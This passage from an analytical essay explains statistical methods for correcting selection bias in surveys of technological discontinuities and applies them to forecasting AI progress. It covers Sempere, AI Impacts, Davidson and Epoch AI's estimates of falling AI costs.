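When a compiler knows each technology's chance of entering the sample, weighting can remove the bias. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator weights each sampled case by one divided by its chance of inclusion. Suppose a register contains 60 famous technologies and 1,200 obscure ones. A compiler draws 30 at random from each group and finds 12 jumps among the famous ones and 3 among the obscure ones. The raw rate is 15 in 60, or 25 percent. But each famous case represents 2 technologies and each obscure one represents 40, so the weighted number of jumps is 24 + 120 = 144, and the weighted rate is 144 in 1,260, or about 11 percent.

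Weighting also makes the estimate less stable, because one more jump among the obscure cases would raise it by about 3 percentage points. Nor can weighting represent a technology that had no chance of selection, such as a village technique that nobody wrote down.

For most existing lists, compilers would have to estimate the chances of inclusion. *A Counterfactual Framework for Estimating Infectious Disease Prevalence under Repeated Testing* (2026) did this for people who took tests because of symptoms or contact with an infected person. In simulations, weighting by the estimated chances gave a figure closer to the true infection rate than the share of positive tests did. The method worked less well when nobody in some groups had taken a test that day. A survey of technologies would have the same problem if it found no data on an entire group, such as eighteenth-century farm tools.

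Stratifying is a simpler option. The compiler divides the list by sector or period, calculates a rate for each part, and averages the rates, weighting each by that part's share of the population. If computing makes up 60 percent of a list but 20 percent of the population, and jumps occur in 30 percent of computing technologies and 10 percent of others, reweighting lowers the overall rate from 22 to 14 percent. This method requires an outside source for the population shares. It also assumes that within each sector, technologies with jumps were no more likely to be listed than those without.

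That assumption failed for many American pollsters in 2016. White voters without college degrees were less likely to answer surveys and more likely to support Donald Trump, but many pollsters did not adjust for education, and adjusting for other traits did not remove the bias. A compiler who adjusts for sector could likewise miss the effect of military funding, if that funding led to both more jumps and better records. Bradley points out that researchers can't check for such bias with the sample alone, because they don't know the outcomes of the missing cases.

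### Worst-case bounds

Manski starts without any assumption about the missing cases. The overall rate is the rate among observed cases times their share of the population, plus the rate among missing cases times their share. Only the rate among missing cases is unknown, and it must lie between 0 and 100 percent.

AI Impacts left about 50 of its roughly 90 suggestions unfinished. As a rough illustration, if each suggestion counts as one trend and 32 percent of the other 40 had a large, robust jump, the rate for all the suggestions would be between 14 percent, if none of the 50 had one, and 70 percent, if all of them did. These bounds cover only technologies that people suggested. For a population of 4,000 technologies in which only the same 40 had been examined, they would be 0.3 and 99.3 percent.

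According to Manski, the statistician William Cochran helped propose a similarly cautious treatment of missing survey answers in 1954, but later judged that it gave errors too large to be useful. Manski suggests adding assumptions one at a time, so that readers can see how much each one narrows the range. If the unfinished suggestions jumped no more often than the finished ones, which is plausible because the researchers favored promising cases, the upper bound falls from 70 to 32 percent, while the lower bound stays at 14 percent. Readers who reject that assumption can still use the wider range. Stronger assumptions give more precise but less credible conclusions, which Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility.

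### Estimating unlisted technologies from overlap

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method can estimate how many technologies are missing from two lists. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* used official and church records to estimate how many deaths neither source had recorded. If a deaths appear in both sources, b only in the official records and c only in the church records, the number missing from both is:

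missing = b × c ÷ a

Suppose an encyclopedia lists 300 technologies, a set of trade journals lists 200, and 60 appear in both. Then 240 appear only in the encyclopedia (b), 140 appear only in the journals (c), and an estimated 560 are on neither list, for a total of 1,000.

The formula assumes that appearing on one list doesn't change a technology's chance of appearing on the other. This assumption fails if both lists favor famous technologies. Suppose there are 200 famous technologies and 2,000 obscure ones, and each list independently includes 80 percent of the famous ones and 5 percent of the obscure ones. Each list will have 260 entries, and about 133 will appear on both. The formula then estimates that 121 technologies are missing from both lists, when the true number is about 1,813. The estimate is too low because the shared preference for famous technologies increases the overlap,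 which makes the lists look more complete than they are.

Medical registers have a similar weakness. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* notes that the hospital doctors who code a diagnosis often also report the case to other registers, which makes estimates of missing cases too low. It recommends at least three sources, so that researchers can check whether two of them depend on each other. The Bohol researchers found that two of their official sources were highly interdependent and combined them before comparing them with the church records. A compiler could do the same with two chronologies with entries copied from the same older book.

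The compiler can also apply the formula separately to groups of technologies with similar chances of being listed. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) assumes only that two lists are independent among cases with the same measured traits. In the example above, separate calculations give the right totals of 200 famous and 2,000 obscure technologies. But the compiler needs a measure of fame that doesn't come from the lists. The estimate for obscure technologies is also sensitive to chance, because only 5 of them appear on both lists. If only 3 had, the estimate would be about 3,300 instead of 2,000.

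However many lists researchers combine, they still need an assumption about the technologies that appear on none of them. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, show that models that fit the overlaps between lists equally well can give very different totals. They advise researchers who can't justify any of the possible assumptions not to publish an estimate.

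A lower limit is easier to defend. *Forgotten Books* (Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues, 2022) estimates how many medieval tales of chivalry and heroism have been lost. Of the 799 works known to survive in six languages, 326 survive in one manuscript and 143 in two. That so many survive in a single copy suggests that many others survive in none. The Chao1 estimator gives a lower limit of about 326² ÷ (2 × 143), or 372, lost works. At most about 68 percent of the works therefore survive, but the figure is 39 percent for English and 81 percent for Irish. Someone compiling a list of technologies could apply the same method by counting the independent sources that mention each one.

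The compiler can't calculate a base rate from the number of missing technologies without knowing how many of them jumped. To estimate this, the compiler could calculate separate totals for technologies with and without jumps. If a list contained 60 percent of those with jumps and 20 percent of those without, its selection ratio would be three. Fame could still distort both percentages, so this would only be a rough check on the guess.

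### Coding the cases

Mistakes in classifying cases can distort a rate even when the sample is good. Epidemiologists correct for inaccurate tests with a formula that also works for coders:

true rate = (observed rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

The detection rate is the share of real jumps that a coder recognizes, and the false alarm rate is the share of other technologies that the coder wrongly marks as jumps. Suppose a coder reports jumps in 24 percent of technologies and recognizes 80 percent of real ones. If the false alarm rate is 10 percent, then 20 percent of the technologies really had jumps, but if it is 20 percent, only about 7 percent did. False alarms have this large an effect because most technologies have no jump, so a coder has many chances to report one wrongly.

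Written rules reduce such errors if the compiler sets them before looking at the cases. They should cover which metric to use, how to draw the earlier trend, and what to do when data are missing. In AI Impacts' survey, Grace relied on personal judgment to decide whether a discontinuity was robust, so nobody knows how often a second person would have agreed.

Two people who code the same cases without consulting each other can measure their agreement, but simple percentages are misleading for rare events. Suppose two coders each find 5 jumps among 50 technologies, and only 2 are the same. They agree on 44 of the 50, or 88 percent, mostly because both marked 42 technologies as having no jump. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

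alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

The agreement statistic is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it is only 0.34. *K-Alpha Calculator* explains that alpha works for any number of coders and can give some disagreements more weight than others. In a survey like Sempere's, a disagreement between "big" and no jump would then count for more than one between "big" and "medium".

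*Mapping the terminology of the early rescue chain*, a research plan for matching emergency-care terms to an international medical classification, sets its thresholds for alpha in advance. Its coders will accept the results if alpha is 0.80 or above and treat them with caution if it is from 0.67 to 0.80. If it is lower, they will re-examine the rules and train further. Disagreements can also reveal a vague rule. In *Assessing Questionable and Responsible Research Practices in Psychology Master’s Theses*, pairs of coders agreed well on most items, but alpha was only 0.66 on whether a thesis reported an effect size, mainly because they disagreed about whether a correlation counted as one.

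Careful coding takes a lot of work. For *Quantitative datasets of societal value, technology and policy for human-water system modelling*, two people coded every document and a third checked 50 at random, and each dataset took 12 to 24 months. A compiler who can't do this for every case can double-code a random part of the sample to estimate how reliable the rest is. Publishing the excluded cases, with reasons, is quick and lets readers calculate worst-case bounds.

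### What deliberately chosen cases do better

With random sampling, most of that effort goes to technologies that never jumped. If 4 percent of technologies have had a large jump, a random sample of 250 will contain about 10. AI Impacts found 10 by studying 38 promising trends. Purposive sampling, or choosing cases because they are likely to be informative, is far more efficient for a researcher who wants to understand jumps.

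Detailed case studies also record details that a yes-or-no code can't, such as what inventors were trying to do, whether anyone predicted the jump, and whether it came from a new idea or from more money. One reader of *observed patterns around major technological advancements* remarked that when inventors were building the first airplanes, experts still disagreed about how birds soar. This fact suggests that a technology can arrive before experts agree on the theory behind it, but a database entry that marks aviation as "big" would leave it out.

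Trends chosen because they had jumped can also show what tends to follow a jump. AI Impacts asked whether a metric that has jumped once is more likely to jump again. Of its 20 trends with any discontinuity, 14 had at least two, but of the 12 with a large, robust one, only 2 had another of that kind. The selection distorts these shares less than it distorts the overall rate of jumps, since every trend in the comparison had one. Some bias remains because a metric with many jumps is easier to notice.

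A pattern found in deliberately chosen cases needs a comparison group before it can help with prediction. Knowing that experts disagreed before eight of ten famous jumps does little to help predict jumps if experts also disagreed before eight of ten ordinary improvements. Purposive samples like these can suggest warning signs, but researchers need random or complete samples to test whether those signs predict jumps.

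### A protocol for a new survey

Suppose a compiler wants to know how many manufactured products have had a large discontinuity. An invented example shows how the survey could work:

1. **State the population and unit.** The population is every type of product that factories in one industrial country sold in 1950. Each of the narrowest headings in that year's production census counts as one product.
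2. **Freeze the sampling frame.** The census has 3,000 headings, of which 600 are in electronics, chemicals and instruments. The compiler compares them with a trade directory from 1950 to see what kinds of product the census missed.
3. **Fix the rules.** Coders will look for a jump worth at least 100 years of progress between 1950 and 2000, using the measure of performance that sellers quoted most often in 1950. They will also record how long each product stayed on sale, so that the compiler can calculate a yearly rate. The compiler publishes these rules before anyone looks up an outcome.
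4. **Draw the sample.** The compiler picks 150 products at random from the 600 and 150 from the other 2,400. The smaller group gets extra cases because jumps are probably more common there.
5. **Test the rules.** Two coders try them on 30 products outside the sample. If alpha is below 0.80, the compiler rewrites the unclear rules and tests them again on new products.
6. **Code every product.** Both coders work separately and record "jump", "no jump" or "unknown". A product with poor data stays in the survey as an unknown.
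7. **Publish everything.** This includes the unknown cases, the disagreements and how the coders settled them.

In this example, the coders get the following results:

| Group | Share of population | Jump | No jump | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics, chemicals and instruments | 20% | 12 | 108 | 30 |
| All other products | 80% | 3 | 87 | 60 |

Among products with a known outcome, 15 of 210 jumped, or 7 percent. But the sample overrepresents the group that jumps more often. The rate is 10 percent in that group and 3.3 percent in the other, and weighting these rates by each group's share of the population gives an overall rate of 4.7 percent.

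That figure assumes that the unknown products jumped as often as the known ones in their group. The compiler can show what happens under weaker assumptions:

| Assumption about unknown products | Rate for the population |
|---|---|
| They jumped as often as known ones | 4.7% |
| They jumped at most twice as often as known ones | 3.2% to 6.1% |
| None | 3.2% to 39.2% |

The 4.7 percent estimate has an interval of roughly 2 to 9 percent from sampling error alone, after adjusting for the unequal weights. The compiler could report a rate of about 5 percent, along with this interval and the table. The upper limit of 39 percent comes mainly from the 60 unknown products in the larger group, so finding records for those products would narrow the range more than adding new products to the sample.

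## Applying these base rates to AI

A researcher surveying technologies could count AI as a research field, as deep learning (training neural networks with many layers), as large language models (deep networks that learn to predict text), or as a single product such as ChatGPT. All four are reasonable units, but they began at different times and resemble different past technologies.

### Which unit AI is

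| Unit | Clock starts | Past cases it resembles | Chance of a large, robust jump in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a field | 1956, at the Dartmouth workshop that named it | Electronics, aviation | 0.5% |
| Deep learning | 2012, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest | Jet propulsion, photolithography | 0.8% |
| Large language models | 2018, when Google released an early one, BERT | Radar, light-emitting diodes | 0.9% |
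| ChatGPT | 2022 | The Segway, video on demand | 0.9% |

The last column is for a unit that has not yet had a large, robust discontinuity. It uses Sempere's assumptions that 10 percent of technologies have one at some point, and that those technologies have a 1 percent chance of it each year. Under these assumptions the starting date matters little, because seventy years without a discontinuity only halve the chance of one.

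The comparison set matters much more. The AI Impacts researcher who replied to Sempere thought that AI might belong with broad categories such as robotics, because the jumps people worry about would change the whole field. For promising categories of that kind, the researcher thought the chance of a jump somewhere in the category's history was about 3 in 7. That is at least four times Sempere's 10 percent, but it includes jumps that hardly matter. For example, the researcher was not concerned about a sudden improvement in diagnosing cancer, but found one in predicting geopolitics more worrying.

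The choice of unit has the opposite effect on failure. AI as a field has survived several collapses in interest, while ChatGPT would count as a failure if a rival replaced it next year, even if the rival were a better language model.

### Sempere's estimate and the GPT-3 dispute

In 2020 Sempere raised his estimate of the chance that a technology jumps at all from 10 percent to 30 percent for AI. He also raised the yearly chance of a jump in a technology that does jump from 1 to 2 percent, so the overall yearly chance rose from about 0.1 to 0.6 percent. He based the change on his judgment and experience as a forecaster, and expected that more thought might alter it substantially.

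A chance of 10 percent means odds of 1 to 9, and 30 percent means odds of 3 to 7. The increase is therefore justified if what Sempere knew about AI was almost four times as likely to be true of a technology that jumps as of one that doesn't. His one example was GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released that year, which he thought might have been a discontinuity.

Readers disputed this, mainly because they disagreed about how to measure progress. One pointed out that researchers had found a regular relationship between a language model's size and its performance, and that OpenAI had built GPT-3 to see whether it would continue. It did, so GPT-3 looked like steady progress in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word. Another replied that only the size of the improvement over the previous best model mattered, not what the researchers had expected. A third argued that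 any important ability, such as reasoning or writing code, could improve suddenly whatever happened to perplexity, but doubted that GPT-3 had been a jump in any of them.

Sempere answered that OpenAI had spent more and built a much larger model sooner than he expected. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Microsoft had set the previous record of 17 billion about four months earlier, and BERT had 340 million in October 2018. GPT-3 was about half a year early on an exponential trend through the two earlier models. It was about 12 years early on a straight line through them, and would count as a moderate discontinuity by that measure. The exponential trend is much more sensible here because model sizes had been multiplying, so the parameter count gives little support to the higher estimate.

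We can't tell from the years since 2020 whether the 30 percent estimate was right. At 2 percent a year, six years without a large, robust jump would lower it only to about 28 percent.

### The default estimate for human-level AI

In 2018, AI Impacts asked the narrower question of whether a large discontinuity was likely around the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability in all areas. Its researchers started from a base rate they considered extremely low and looked for reasons to expect AGI to be different. They examined eleven arguments and found none compelling, though they called the question open.

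Many of the researchers' replies have the same logic. If a feature of AGI is common among technologies, and large jumps are rare, then the feature can't cause large jumps often. For example, one argument for a jump is that a company that has trained one AGI could quickly run a huge number of copies. They reply that anyone can copy an audio player just as easily, and a new one causes no jump because it replaces copies of a player that was only slightly worse. Another argument is that intelligence may depend on a single simple idea, which someone will discover all at once. They reply that people have discovered many simple things without causing a large discontinuity.

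The strength of these replies depends on the base rate, which Grace had revised upward by 2020. If jumps are more common, copying or simplicity may have caused some of them. Finding out would require checking the individual cases.

Other replies concern the metric and don't depend on a low base rate. Humans achieve far more than chimpanzees although the two separated recently in evolutionary terms, which suggests that a small improvement in brains can have enormous effects. AI Impacts replies that evolution was not selecting for physics or engineering. It was selecting for short-term physical and social success, and early humans may not have been far ahead of their relatives by that measure.

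AI Impacts gave too little weight to the argument that uneven skills can cause sudden jumps. A driverless car has to be good enough at everything before anyone can let it drive alone, and by then it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles. Safety for cyclists could therefore jump when such cars become common. AI Impacts replied that this should happen whenever one process replaces another, yet large discontinuities seem rare. It also replied that people can usually combine a machine's strengths with their own before it replaces them. But the transatlantic speed record jumped in this way in 1919, once airplanes had enough range to compete. AI must similarly be good enough at every part of a job to do it without human help, so the number of jobs it can do alone could jump even if each underlying skill improved smoothly.

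### Davidson's reference classes

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated when AGI would arrive rather than whether it would come with a jump. His *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021) deliberately ignored most of what people know about AI. It relied on when the field began, the fact that it had not yet succeeded, and how often comparable efforts succeed. He considered four reference classes:

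- ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to develop;
- high-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020;
- technological developments that transformed work and society;
- notable mathematical conjectures, which mathematicians had resolved at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year.

Davidson used these classes as loose constraints on the chance of success in the field's first year, and settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central value. Each year of failure then lowers the chance for the next. If the chance in the first year is 1/m and n years have passed without success, the chance of success within the next k years is:

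k ÷ (m + n + k − 1)

By 2020, 64 years had passed since 1956. With m = 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 16/379, or about 4 percent. The ends of the range for m give 1.5 and 9 percent. Davidson also counted growth in research and computing power instead of calendar years, which raised his central estimate to about 8 percent, with a range from 1 to 18 percent.

None of the classes is a random sample, and Davidson dealt with this mainly by keeping the range wide. Selection could bias the estimate in either direction. People usually judge feasibility in hindsight, so a list of feasible technologies is likely to leave out projects that turned out to be impossible. The bias may run the other way for conjectures, because a conjecture proved within a month seldom becomes notable.

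Low first-year chances also make the choice of unit matter less. With m = 300, which means a first-year chance of about 1 in 300, the chance of success in the ten years after 2026 is 2.6 percent counting from 1956 and 3.1 percent counting from the start of deep learning in 2012. A forecaster who knew nothing and gave the first year a 50 percent chance would get 12 percent counting from 1956 and 40 percent counting from 2012.

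All three estimates date from when the most advanced language model was GPT-3 or weaker. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now tests models on tasks from its own employees' work, which a forecaster in 2020 would have had little reason to do. In November 2026 it tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on its general capabilities index. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none met the standard it sets for an employee.

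### Epoch AI's comparison of falling prices

In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Roodman tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

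*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) compares this fall with those of four other technologies. *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) gives the years each series covers, and the yearly falls in the table follow from the published ratios.

| Technology | Years covered | AI's price fell faster by a factor of | Yearly fall | Time for the price to halve |
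|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2021–2026 | – | 92% | 3 months |
| DNA sequencing | 2001–2022 | 4 | 47% | 13 months |
| Computing | 1940–2001 | 6 | 35% | 19 months |
| Lithium batteries | 1991–2024 | 18 | 13% | 5 years |
| Electricity | 1892–1973 | 54 | 5% | 15 years |

"Four times faster" means the price of AI halved four times as often as the price of DNA sequencing, not that 13 is four times the figure for DNA sequencing.

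Roodman and Bye's summary gives no rule for choosing the four, apart from a joke that nobody has good data on the early price of the wheel. All four are famous successes with decades of price records, so the list has both survivorship and documentation bias. But only a missing technology whose price fell faster than AI's could take first place from AI, so leaving out technologies that never became cheaper does not affect this claim.

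#### A wider set

Farmer and Lafond's 66 technologies contain no such case, since none of their costs fell by anywhere near 92 percent a year. Among the 28 domains that Magee's group measured at MIT, even the fastest, optical transmission of information, took more than a year to double on its performance metric. Singh and colleagues' estimates for 1,757 patent domains come closer. The highest, for software that manages computer networks, is 228.8 percent a year, or about a tenfold annual improvement if that figure is the exponent k in their curve. They predicted it from patent citations rather than measuring it, but a tenfold improvement would fall within the range of 7-fold to 19-fold that Roodman and Bye report for different kinds of AI benchmark. Adding software to the comparison could therefore make the result much closer.

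The length of each series also matters. The AI series covers five years, while the others cover between 21 and 81, and averaging over a long period hides a technology's fastest years. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell 21-fold in the year to October 2008, from about $7 million to about $340,000. That was faster than AI's average fall, though not its fastest ones. In the five years to October 2011, the cost of sequencing fell about 4-fold a year on average. AI still comes first over five years, but its price halved less than twice as often as the cost of sequencing, rather than four times as often.

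TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) raises two further problems with the dates. The detailed AI data begin only in 2023, with earlier figures estimated, and the series for computing and electricity ended decades ago. Leaving out the later years probably makes the costs of these older technologies appear to have fallen faster than they did overall, since computing costs have fallen more slowly in recent years and electricity stopped getting steadily cheaper after 1973.

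Computing is also a component of AI. Cheaper chips make models cheaper to run, so the list partly compares a technology with one of its own parts.

#### Whether the metrics match

A benchmark score is a less reliable unit than a kilowatt-hour, but it holds performance roughly constant, much as hedonic regression does for televisions. A bigger difference is that Epoch AI starts tracking the price of a level of performance when that level is new and expensive. Roodman and Bye found that the price falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later, perhaps because companies can briefly charge a premium before rivals catch up. Even the slower rate exceeds the average for DNA sequencing of about 1.9-fold a year.

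Other studies also find that benchmark prices are falling fast, but their estimates of the rate vary. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a fall of 5-fold to 10-fold a year, and cites other work that found 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another.

The ranking is less certain if the metric is what customers pay. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and used three methods to calculate how fast prices fell. The first follows the same model from month to month, as statistical agencies do for software. The second adjusts for quality, using benchmark scores. The third measures the price of a completed task. That price had stopped falling, because newer models write out long chains of reasoning and so use more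 tokens (the fragments of text that companies charge for).

Zhu measures these falls in log points, which are changes in the natural logarithm of the price. A fall of 0.10 log points is about 10 percent, and a fall of 0.73 is about 52 percent. On the same scale, the price of DNA sequencing fell by about 0.64 a year, computing by 0.43, batteries by 0.14 and electricity by 0.05.

| Metric for AI | Yearly fall in log points | AI's place among the five |
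|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a benchmark score (Roodman) | 2.56 | First |
| Posted price, adjusted for quality (Zhu) | 0.73 | First, narrowly |
| Posted price of the same model (Zhu) | 0.10 | Fourth |
| Price of a completed task (Zhu) | About 0 | Last |

The lower two rows are unfair to AI, because the price of one unchanged model of computer would also have fallen much more slowly than the price of a calculation. Zhu's quality-adjusted price is more comparable to the other four series. AI still ranks first on that metric, but its lead is too small to call its fall in price unprecedented.

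#### How fast progress hides a jump

The speed of AI progress also affects its chance of a discontinuity, because AI Impacts measures jumps in years of earlier progress. Ten years of progress cuts the price of lithium batteries roughly fourfold, but at AI's rate of 13-fold a year, it would cut the price of a benchmark score more than a hundred-billion-fold. If that price fell tenfold overnight, AI Impacts' formula would count the drop as less than one year of progress.

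One of Sempere's readers made a similar point about spending. If the United States had secretly run a trillion-dollar AI project in 2020, it would have spent ten thousand times as much as the largest known projects, which cost about $100 million. Given how fast the computing power used in AI was then growing, this would have put the project slightly under four years ahead. It would have transformed the field without counting as even a moderate discontinuity. We can therefore learn very little from the base rate of large discontinuities about the sudden changes in AI that governments and companies would most want to foresee.

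### Selection inside AI data

Selection also affects AI's own record. Epoch AI can track the price of a benchmark score only after some model has reached it. No model has met Epoch AI's employee standard, so that level of performance has no price yet and can't lower the average rate of price decline. TechSpot notes that the cost of a given score on one difficult mathematics benchmark barely changed between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply. A survey that ended in early 2026 would have recorded that cost as flat.

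Benchmarks can also leak into the text companies use to train their models, which raises scores without improving ability. This can distort estimates of progress even when it barely affects the ranking of models. When Zhu removed the benchmarks suspected of leaking, the ranking hardly changed (a correlation of 0.998), but the yearly fall in price changed by 0.49 log points, about two-thirds of the original 0.73.

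Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, describes a subtler problem. Ho and colleagues had estimated in 2024 how quickly better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level of performance. They compared language models that companies and universities had built in different years. In Whitfill's simplified version, a model's prediction error L depends on the amount of training data D and the year Y:

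ln L = constant − β ln D − β_year × (Y − Y₀) − βε

Here β is the benefit of more data, β_year is the improvement that comes with time, and ε is how much better a laboratory's algorithms are than usual for that year. The rate of algorithmic progress is β_year divided by β. Researchers can't observe ε, and a laboratory may choose how much data to use after learning how good its algorithms are.

The calculation understates algorithmic progress if laboratories with better algorithms also use more data, because it then attributes some of the algorithms' effect to data. It overstates progress if those laboratories use less data because they can already beat their rivals without more. Whitfill considers both plausible. In simulations with a true rate of 45 percent a year, the estimate was 16.5 percent when the correlation between data and hidden quality was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5.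 These figures depend on how much laboratories differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

Some evidence suggests that the real estimate is too high. β was about 0.37 in experiments that changed the amount of data while keeping the algorithm fixed, but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' data. Dividing by the smaller number makes algorithmic progress look about nine times as fast. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two kinds of study differ in other ways, and Ho and colleagues attributed the gap to the scale of the models in their data. Adding more published models would not resolve the discrepancy, because each laboratory would still have chosen its own data. Whitfill recommends experiments that assign computing power or algorithms at random.

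### Whether AI belongs to any past population

Some people reject all these comparisons because AI may speed up its own development. Technology has not substantially improved the human brains that produced nearly all of it. An AI that did AI research could improve itself, and each improvement would make the next one easier. Sempere accepted that his probabilities might apply only while humans do the research.

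AI Impacts replied that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely become fast and persistent enough to dominate the world. Machinists, for example, use machine tools to make better machine tools, and engineers use computers to design faster chips. Computing costs fell by an average of about 35 percent a year for six decades while such a loop was operating.

This reply is weak because people remained essential in all those loops, and the slowest step limits the speed of the whole. If AI does half of the work in AI research ten times as fast as people, and people do the other half at their old speed, research as a whole becomes only 1.8 times as fast. If AI does 95 percent of the work, research becomes about 7 times as fast. If AI does all of it, research becomes 10 times as fast, and people no longer limit how much faster the next generation of AI can make it. No past technology has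 taken over all of the research that improves it, so no survey contains the case that matters most. As of October 2026, AI had not done so either. Stewart reports that leading models could not yet automate AI research and development when tested on Epoch AI's InnovationEval benchmark.

AI Impacts points out that self-improvement would also not be a discontinuity in the strict sense, because each step would be only a little faster than the last. A forecaster who expects self-improvement needs evidence about how often progress accelerates, which most surveys of jumps don't measure.

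Even so, a weak prior can discipline a forecast for a technology that may be exceptional. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance that AI will come to drive its own development within ten years, and thinks no past rate would then apply. In the other 70 percent of cases, the forecaster uses a 1 percent chance of a large jump. The overall chance is then:

0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × (chance of a jump if AI is exceptional)

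Without an estimate of the last term, the answer lies between 0.7 and 30.7 percent. Someone who claims that the overall chance is 50 percent must believe that AI is at least 49 percent likely to be exceptional, and can be asked to defend that number separately. This method is useful because it requires people to state how likely the exception is. It doesn't make the 1 percent more accurate, and if someone is nearly sure that AI will automate its own research, the historical rate hardly affects their result.

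### When direct evidence should outweigh the base rate

The formula for regression to the mean, m + r(x − m), can also combine a base rate, m, with a technology's own record, x. It is a weighted average with weight r on the record. Suppose the price of the average technology falls by 0.08 log points a year, and the price of AI has fallen by 2.56 log points a year. If r is 0.8, the expected future fall is about 2.06 log points, or nearly 8-fold, a year. If r is 0.3, it is about 2.3-fold a year. Farmer and Lafond's finding that cost trends tend to persist supports the higher weight. AI's own record should therefore count for far more than the history of batteries and electricity in forecasting its price over the next year or two.

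Direct evidence deserves this much weight when it measures nearly the same thing that is being forecast and covers a similar length of time. A five-year record is a poor guide to the next thirty years, particularly if what drove it can't continue. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Spending can't keep growing at that pace for decades, so a long-term forecast should rely more on what happened to other technologies when investment in them slowed.

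The same reasoning applies to faded hype. The Economist's figures imply that between 30 and 80 percent of hyped technologies faded, but many of those never found a mass market, so a forecaster should not apply this range to AI as if AI were still an untested idea. The forecaster can leave out technologies that failed before reaching AI's present stage, as the forecast for Joe Biden left out the shortest presidential terms. Language models have passed the stage at which the Segway failed. Stewart gives annualized revenues of $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI, and reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled.

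One reader of Roodman and Bye's summary objected that AI companies make large losses, so prices may have fallen partly because the companies subsidize their users. If so, some of today's demand might disappear once the subsidy ended. Anthropic's annualized revenue is well above the roughly $40 billion a year it was spending on computing and infrastructure. That makes a very large subsidy less likely there, though it also has other costs, such as salaries.

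AI's wide use does not show that it will meet larger expectations, such as replacing most office workers or doing scientific research unaided. Each of these expectations is a separate case with its own date and test. For them, the rate at which hype has faded in past cases is still a reasonable starting point, because AI has not yet passed the stage at which such hopes usually fail. Epoch AI's test of models on its own employees' tasks is direct evidence that they fell short in November 2026. It is much weaker evidence about 2028, since their predecessors had also seemed unable to progress on difficult mathematics until shortly before the price of solving it fell sharply.
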